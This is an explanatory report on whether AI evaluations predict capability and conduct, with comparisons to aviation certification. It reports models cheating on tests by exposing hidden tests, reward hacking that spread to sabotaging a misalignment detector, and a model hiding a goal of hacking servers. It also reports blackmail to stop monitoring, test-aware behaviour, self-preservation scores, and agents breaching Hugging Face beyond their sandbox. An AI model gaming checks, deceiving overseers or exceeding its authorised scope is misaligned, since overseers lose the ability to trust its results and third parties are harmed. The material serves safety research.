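Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen, who works at AISI, and colleagues compared the usual budgets for five other benchmarks with much larger ones. Their average gains, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own scale, were:

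| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain, with variation across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
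| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or, in hacking, by trying an exploit.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR uses a 50% time horizon for software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives a model over a hundred tasks of different lengths and fits a curve of the form

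P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P is the chance of success, t the time a skilled person needs, h the horizon and b a number that describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol made this calculation difficult because it often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In June it published three estimates:

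| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the estimates robust.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding cheating attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR also believes that the prompt and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats, so different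 instructions might have changed all three figures.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of others.

### The search for a conversion law

Aircraft don't have one fixed level of performance either. An airliner's stall speed, below which its wings cannot hold it up, rises with the square root of its weight. If it stalls at 110 knots when it weighs 60 tonnes, it will stall at about 115 knots at 66 tonnes. Lowering the flaps reduces the stall speed, and thin air raises the true speed at which the aircraft stalls. Engineers can account for these effects with the lift equation and a measured coefficient for each flap setting, just as they correct take-off measurements to standard atmospheric conditions.

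A model's dependence on its harness and budget would therefore not be a serious problem if evaluators had a law for converting a score from one set of conditions to another. There are several candidates for such a law.

The best-established relations concern training. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a well-known one in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. When N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, L is about 1.94. Doubling both N and D reduces it to about 1.89. Other researchers later disputed the exact constants, but formulas of this type can be accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

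But a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.89 doesn't show whether the model has learned to break into a network. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to forecast. The formula doesn't include the harness.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget a model can use during a task added roughly the same number of points to its success rate on AISI's cyber tasks. To illustrate the risk, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If that rate held, the same model would reach 55% at 1.25 billion tokens. The rate can't hold indefinitely, because no success rate exceeds 100%, and the HealthBench results show that some curves flatten almost at once. AISI lists predicting results at large token budgets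 from runs at small ones as an open problem, so nobody can yet give a reliable margin of error for this extrapolation.

AISI also reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises with the time a person would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. With an exponent of 1, a one-hour task should take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which suggests a ratio nearer to a thousand. The relation may help evaluators avoid setting a token budget far too low, but it is too imprecise to convert a score.

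Trends in combined benchmark scores predict how future models will do under the same test conditions. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even if horizons doubled every 4.7 months, that range would cover about ten months of progress. AISI's cyber trend then made the more dangerous kind of error by underestimating capability, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly exceeded it. The slope also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

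The last candidate is a standard allowance for improvements made after training. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 survey which found that some techniques improved performance as much as training with 10 to 100 times the computing would. For comparison, if engineers knew the density of the air only to within a tenfold range, their highest predicted take-off speed would be about three times their lowest.

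Even the direction of the effect can change. On one benchmark of research questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the same specialised harness improved some models and made others worse. Liu and Han found that one programming harness trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached a length limit. With another model, it led one of the same rivals by 14 points. ARC Prize's results are similarly surprising, since Astra did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. The lift equation would be this unreliable only if heavier aeroplanes sometimes took off at lower speeds and engineers could not predict which ones.

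### What a failed attempt shows

A model's test score depends on the elicitation method, meaning how someone tries to draw out its abilities. For safety, the relevant capability is the highest score the model could reach with any method users might apply, including methods nobody has invented yet. This maximum may be a fixed property of the model file, but evaluators can try only some of the methods. If the model does not cheat and the scoring is sound, each score is a lower bound on the maximum. Success at a dangerous task therefore shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with another method.

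How far a failure should reassure anyone depends on the quality of the elicitation. Suppose evaluators think a model is as likely as not to have some dangerous capability, and that their set-up would reveal it 60% of the time if it existed. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the capability is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%.

If the set-up would reveal the capability 95% of the time, the probability falls to 5%. But evaluators rarely know either figure. Repeating the test doesn't help if every run has the same fault. If the harness erases the model's memory, for example, even a thousand runs won't show what the model can do with memory.

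Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result gave little evidence of whether it could attack what lay beyond them. A newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. A reassuring result can therefore soon go out of date, though the later success doesn't prove that the earlier version could have completed both ranges.

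A model may also underperform deliberately if its training has led it to hide an ability. Evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

### Better elicitation and safety margins

One remedy is to set standards for elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report performance over a range of budgets, state the rules of the test, and compare models at matched budgets. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that raising them further would not let a model solve harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues recommend estimating the most a model can do by running it on several harnesses and taking the best result. Liu and Han would add a repeat run, so that evaluators don't mistake random variation for an effect of the harness.

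Such standards would have caught the problem with ARC-AGI-3, but only after someone had built a harness with a better memory. They cannot cover harnesses that don't exist yet. Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer to tell them how to get the best performance from a model. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max METR relied partly on the company's statements about elicitation.

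Fine-tuning a model before a test can remove refusals and may reveal abilities that prompting alone does not. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had created the weakness themselves and had good examples of the task to train on. Evaluators may have no examples of an attack that nobody has carried out.

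Some of this is already in developers' frameworks. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025 and still METR's reference in June 2026, calls for tests that approximate what an attacker could get out of the model. Testers are supposed to use the model's strongest settings, the best available harness and a version that hardly ever refuses. METR received such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls "railfree", presumably because it lacked the usual safeguards. But the framework doesn't specify how many tokens are enough, and AISI's results suggest that the number of tokens can determine a test's outcome.

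Another remedy is to act before a model reaches a dangerous level. Like the 1.5 factor for wings, this protects only against errors of limited size. Suppose a regulator considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches 10 hours, a fourfold margin. If a larger budget lengthens the measured horizon sevenfold, as in AISI's tests, a model first measured at 8 hours would reach 56, past both limits.

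METR has instead used a margin of time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and still found the risk from further development low, but said it could not rule out a sharp break from the trend. AISI's own cyber trend has since broken, so a margin based on past progress needs a large allowance for surprises.

Evaluators can also test again when conditions change. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full reassessment when a model had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would produce, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents. They chose the figures by judgement, because there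 is no known law for how much a model can improve before an old test stops being informative.

A trigger based on training would also have missed the change of harness that transformed the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Retesting after every software update would be impractical, because popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, by a count Liu and Han cite. It would also usually be unnecessary, since in a study they cite, 35 successive releases of one harness brought a fixed model no significant gain. A better trigger would be a large fall in price or a new kind of help, such as a memory that earlier harnesses lacked.

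The fall in prices is at least partly predictable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running AI at a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $10,000 in computing today would cost about $100 in two years. Evaluators could therefore test with budgets that few attackers can afford yet, and learn what many attackers may soon be able to do.

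## Does an AI model's behaviour in tests predict its behaviour in use?

A model that could break into a bank may never try to. Developers therefore test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, for example by giving it chances to deceive a user and counting how often it does. They want to draw conclusions about many millions of conversations from a few thousand such tests.

Engineers can use rig tests to predict how a wing will behave in flight because its behaviour varies smoothly between tested loads and is the same on a rig as in the air. Both assumptions can fail for an AI model. Training on one narrow task can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, which testers may not think to check. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result. A developer who has ruled out one of these problems may still face the other.

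### Six thousand flawed programs

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after a model is trained on bad examples of one narrow task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this result in February 2025 and published the journal account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But it also told a user who complained about a husband to consider hiring a hitman, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans.

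On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The rate also depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

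As controls, Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these models showed similar misconduct, so the team suspects that the intent behind the examples matters more than the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect as bad code by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. They also got it with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each answer and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Their grader rewarded wrong answers but gave the model only a number, so the model can't have picked up its wider misconduct by imitating a malicious author.

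The argument from similarity lets a helicopter maker reuse old data for an unchanged part. Fine-tuning undermines this argument for an AI model because it adjusts numbers the model uses for everything, so a developer can't assume that any behaviour is unaffected.

### From cheating to sabotage

Few developers would deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but many use reinforcement learning on programming tasks. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task. For example, it might make a program exit before any of the checks run.

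In late 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks with such loopholes. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Anthropic put the rate of this sabotage at 12%. In another test, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then made up a harmless goal to tell the user.

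In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end. Its misconduct in other situations rose along with the cheating, for instance in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Its misconduct in those situations did not rise in the runs where it never learned to cheat.

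Cheating in training doesn't always lead to misconduct this widespread. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. So a developer who finds that a model cheated in training can't tell from that alone how widely it will misbehave.

The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, which is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour. Strict prompts against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely, according to a headline in The Decoder. One plausible explanation is that a model cheating with permission does not learn to act like a rule-breaker.

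*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a single such prompt almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three narrow sets of bad examples. Jose and Stastny also found that this worked, but they cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

### Repairs that pass the standard questions

After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by training the model further on about 200 harmless examples. They measured this with 44 test questions, and later work has shown that such questions can leave much misalignment undetected.

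In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed remedies for misalignment, first with the usual questions and then with slightly changed ones. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the prompt also asked for the answer in a Python code template, which resembled the training examples. With the same template, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

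In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and the 20% that contained fish were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

After training with an inoculation prompt, prompts that resembled it could trigger the misconduct again, even when they had the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and found significant misalignment when the questions included cues from that training. In Betley's work, this was a control experiment, and the model had appeared aligned on the standard questions.

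These experiments are small and artificial, and the remedies reduced misconduct even when the triggers were present. But developers rarely know exactly what bad examples their training data contains, so they would not know which triggers to test. The ATR's certifiers had a similar problem, because their icing charts did not include drizzle.

Asking the model about its attitudes may not help either. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent the spread by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view under direct questioning and in debates, and it rated examples of its own cheating more favourably. These responses suggested that the training would help, but it made the problem worse. After the model learned to cheat, its misconduct scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25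 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for a corresponding pattern in its internal activity.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two methods at OpenAI to compare how GPT-5.2 behaves in tests of its conduct and in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It also counts instances of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the answer.

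| Measure | Tests of conduct | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning states that this is a test of alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The separate call mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its near-perfect score shows that the tests were recognisable, but not that GPT-5.2 recognised them while working on the task.

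*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internals of six openly available models. The study derived an internal direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt announcing a real user and one announcing an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, this direction separated test questions from real conversations clearly better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers did, with a correlation of at most 0.19. The internal measure might reflect differences in style or subject between the test questions and the real conversations, which would partly explain the weak agreement.

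A model's awareness that it is being tested can rise during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had increased from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Some developers now track it before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar levels of stated awareness in safety tests and ordinary use, except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarks that the user is attempting a jailbreak. It also warns that a model may be aware without saying so. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document describing how an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

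How much could this distort a result? Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, the measured rate of misconduct is

(1 − a) × m.

If the true misconduct rate, m, is 10% and the share of tests the model recognises, a, is 20.6%, the measured rate is about 8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If a is 99%, the measured rate is 0.1%, a hundredth of the true rate. The error could be larger if the most tempting scenarios are also the easiest to recognise, and it could be smaller if recognition doesn't always prevent misconduct.

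### Changing awareness to see what follows

Researchers have tried to change whether models are aware of being tested, to see whether their behaviour changes too. Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that this awareness reduced covert misconduct and that a lack of it increased such misconduct.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers told a model that nobody was monitoring it. At first, the model cheated in 16% of attempts, and never when it doubted the claim. After the researchers trained it on synthetic documents, it doubted the claim much less often and cheated in 58% of attempts. When they told the model that it was monitored, it did not cheat in any of its 100 attempts, before or after the training.

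A tester who relied on the monitored runs would therefore have missed the problem completely. But cheating also rose from 33% to 67% among responses that did not doubt the claim, so the documents probably changed something besides the model's view of whether it was being watched. Being unmonitored is also not quite the same as being outside a test.

Other experiments change the model's internal activity while it answers, a technique called steering. This works in at least one case where the right answer is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code only during evaluations. Steering the model towards the pattern of activity associated with ordinary use reduced this behaviour.

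Results vary for behaviour that nobody has trained in on purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness left one model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while increasing it cut the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. In a second model, both changes lowered the score. If awareness had been hiding a strong tendency towards self-preservation, suppressing awareness should have raised the scores, but neither score rose. Steering can also disrupt a model in other ways, which would explain why opposite changes both lowered the second model's score.

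If a model often recognises that it is being tested, that is therefore a good reason to distrust a reassuring result, but it does not show whether the model will behave better or worse in use than it did in the test.

### What the tests caught in 2026

Laboratory studies can show that a failure is possible. Events in 2026 give some indication of whether tests reveal such failures in time.

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs contained at least one (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%). If AISI had stopped after ten runs, it would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. But the 8% applies to those test conditions, and nobody can convert it into a rate for ordinary use.

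In July, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, and the testing did not reveal the danger until the agents had done harm. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

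If METR is right, GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's June tests was a partial warning. But the cheating took place inside the test tasks, so it gave little indication that agents might attack an outside company.

METR's explanation also suggests that a test can overstate misconduct, because some of what agents do to investigate a scorer may never happen in use. Ordinary conversations have no scorer, and Williams and colleagues found metagaming in only 0.12% of them. But agents at work may still face something similar to a scorer, such as an automatic check that decides whether a program is finished.

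The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved its planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Because the public never got the model, nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in public use.

Public incidents will tend to make tests look less predictive than they are. Developers hold back or retrain models that fail, so the tests' warnings are seldom confirmed, while models that pass go into use, where people can discover problems the tests missed.

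### How much carries over

Much of model behaviour is regular. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from a few known ones. For the eight models it lists, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score and 0.5 to 4 points with ten. These benchmarks mostly measure ability, but there is similar evidence about conduct.

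Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. They counted each type of misconduct in the new replies and compared the rates with those seen after the new model's release. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

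For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better on the rates that changed most. The overall result weakens the case for the simulation but strengthens the case that behaviour is regular across releases, because it means that the rates of many kinds of misconduct hardly changed.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the gap came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The team estimates that without those differences, its largest error for any type of misconduct would have been about 2.5-fold.

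Some of the effects of bad training data are also predictable. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested ways to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a particular kind of misconduct. Leading models did little better than chance when asked directly. The study also tested a simple formula that combined past frequencies with an AI system's ratings of how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. Given one case where misconduct increased and one where it didn't, the formula ranked them correctly 80% of the time, even for new datasets and stronger models. But the study measured misconduct with multiple-choice questions, and filtering data with the ratings had no clear benefit in open conversation.

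Part of the regularity has an identifiable internal cause. Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned versions. Nadaf found a related structure in a smaller model before any bad training. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

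These findings make emergent misalignment easier to understand, but they don't yet provide a reliable rule for predicting it. In Nadaf's model, training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching caused slightly more misalignment than training on insecure code they hadn't requested. Betley's team had found the reverse in GPT-4o.

### What would justify interpolation

Flutter testing works because testers can order the conditions by airspeed, damping changes gradually with airspeed, and low damping warns that flutter is near. Testers of an AI model would need an equivalent for each.

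They would first need to measure how similar two situations are to the model, which may differ from how similar they look to a person. A person would see a road trip and a fishing trip as nearly the same, for example, but a model may not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible measure, the similarity between the model's internal states. Prompts tended to bring back more of the suppressed misconduct when they put the model in a state close to the one that the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparing the texts did.

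Behaviour would also have to change gradually along the chosen measure. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, while on others it appeared abruptly above a threshold. Tests at 10% and 90% could miss the peak. The share of bad data may be the wrong measure, but nobody has yet shown that misbehaviour changes gradually along a better one.

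The toxic persona feature could serve as a warning sign, because Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes indicated misalignment before the model's sampled answers did. To use it as test crews use damping, developers would need to know what level is safe and confirm that limit on models that weren't used to set it.

None of this would help if the model behaved differently in every test than in real use. Test conditions would have to match those in real use in everything the model responds to, including its tools and instructions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the exact configuration they tested and which claims about use the results support.

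Developers can avoid interpolation by drawing test cases at random from real use, as Williams and colleagues did. In their simulations, all three signs of awareness occurred at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. But random sampling has the limit that Butler and Finelli described for flight software. By the 3/n rule, developers would need 30 million simulated conversations without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million in total. Even 30 million would support the claim only if people used the new model much as they had used the old one.

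## How does aviation assess pilots and machine-learning software?

An airliner's safety depends partly on its two pilots, and nobody can work out what they will do from a drawing or a program. Pilots learn largely from examples, may handle one emergency well and a similar one badly, and know when an examiner is watching. Aviation has been approving pilots for about a century. It has more recently begun to approve software that learns from data, but in a very different way. Examiners sample a pilot's behaviour throughout a career, whereas regulators want the software to stop learning before they approve it and to do only a small task that engineers can specify.

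### Qualifying a pilot

Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, in *To Certify or Qualify AI*, distinguish between certifying an aircraft and qualifying a pilot. An aircraft's certificate needs no renewal as long as the owner maintains the aircraft, although a major alteration needs a new approval. Testers try to cover every environment in which the aircraft might operate, and expect the crew to stay within its limits. A pilot could face an infinite number of situations, so examiners can present only a sample, chosen to test judgement and teamwork. They repeat the tests every year. Examiners cannot measure a pilot's complacency as a mechanic measures a crack in a wing, and Krueger and colleagues write that there is "no ability to objectively know" whether a pilot has changed.

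A US airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience. This requirement assumes that skill gained in small aircraft carries over to large ones, but hours alone are weak evidence that it does. Congress raised the minimum for co-pilots after an airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, although both of its pilots had flown more than 1,500 hours.

To fly a particular model of airliner, a pilot also needs a type rating, which requires training and a test on that model. Simulators are now so realistic that an experienced pilot's first flight in the real aircraft can carry passengers, with a training captain in the other seat. When several versions of an aircraft share a rating, regulators assume that habits from one version will suit another. Pilots of earlier 737s moved to the MAX after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS.

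Skills fade, so European airline pilots return to the simulator for a check about every six months. They always know they are being tested, as AI models sometimes do. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the standard US tests, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were worse and varied much more from pilot to pilot when the same emergencies came as a surprise. A routine check therefore mostly measures what a pilot can do when expecting an emergency. Airlines also analyse recorded flight data to learn what crews do on ordinary days, and European rules require this analysis for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes.

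Medical checks assume that most dangerous illnesses give some warning. US airline captains have an examination every year until they are 40 and every six months after that. Many authorities accept a pilot on a two-person crew whose chance of sudden incapacity is at most 1% a year, and they justify this "1% rule" much as engineers justify a design. One per cent a year is about one in a million per hour. About a tenth of a one-hour flight is critical, and simulator experiments suggested that the other pilot would fail to take over safely in about one critical case in a hundred. This gives

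10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The calculation assumes that the two pilots do not fall ill together, which is why many airlines give them different meals. It also assumes that pilots are honest with their doctors and employers. The Germanwings co-pilot had hidden his psychiatric illness from his employer. The 1% rule also does not cover the risk that a pilot crashes deliberately, because it covers only the risk that a pilot collapses.

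The second pilot also guards against mistakes, but two pilots' mistakes are less independent than their heart attacks, because the same situation can mislead both. On Air France 447, both co-pilots faced the same confusing speed readings, and neither diagnosed the stall. Two copies of one AI model would provide much less protection than two pilots, since an input that misleads one copy will usually mislead the other.

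### What a few hours of checking can show

A simulator check lasts about four hours. If a pilot makes no serious mistakes in that time, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence only that the pilot makes them less than once every 80 minutes on average. Examiners learn more by filling the session with emergencies, but a pilot who fails one emergency in four still has about a 6% chance of handling ten in a row. Nearly all of an examiner's confidence in a pilot must therefore come from evidence other than the simulator check.

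Pilot tests are informative in large part because people are alike. Examiners have watched thousands of pilots and know which skills go together, and how tiredness, alcohol and age affect them. Someone who can land in a strong crosswind with one engine can almost certainly land in calm air with two. AI models also resemble one another to some extent, since a few benchmark scores predict many others. But one fine-tuned model behaved worse when fishing was mentioned, which nobody would expect of a person.

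A pilot's training record also helps, because instructors have noted weaknesses over many years. An AI developer can log training in more detail than any flight school, but cannot yet tell from the log which rare behaviours the model has learned. A model also gains experience in use faster than any pilot, because many copies work at once. A course on a new radio does not change a pilot's views on following the rules, but training a model on one narrow task can change unrelated behaviour, so its record in use loses some of its value when the developer trains it further.

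Examiners can also usually assume that a pilot who knows how to fly safely will try to, because the pilot is aboard and could lose their licence. A crash can't injure a model, and developers have no grounds to assume that the prospect of being withdrawn from service would make it careful. Companies have money and reputations at stake, but that motivates their staff rather than the model.

Software has the advantage on Krueger's point about change, because anyone with two copies of a model file can compare them to see whether any number differs. The comparison does not show how a difference affects behaviour, though, and customers who use a model over the internet do not have the files to compare.

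Even if AI had a counterpart to every one of these supports, qualification would justify only a modest claim. Nobody claims that a qualified pilot makes a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours. Aviation limits the risk from pilot error with a second pilot, warning systems and controllers, and by designing aircraft so that most mistakes are survivable.

### Rules for software that has stopped learning

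Aviation assigns software a development assurance level from A to E, based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic conditions, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor ones. Regulators have so far kept machine learning near the bottom of this scale.

EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no such answers. They leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. EASA opened the proposal to public comment for three months. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More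 AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will fit the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

EASA explores future rules in non-binding concept papers. The second issue, from 2024, covers AI that assists people or works under their control. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and operations that do not require a human user to be present.

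*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes Europe as writing standards first and the United States as starting with applications. Under its current guidance, EASA will initially accept only supervised learning that takes place before the software enters service, and nothing at levels A or B. The FAA's 2024 roadmap contains principles rather than detailed rules, including working upwards from low-risk uses and distinguishing "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. It warns that an adaptive system may change "in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

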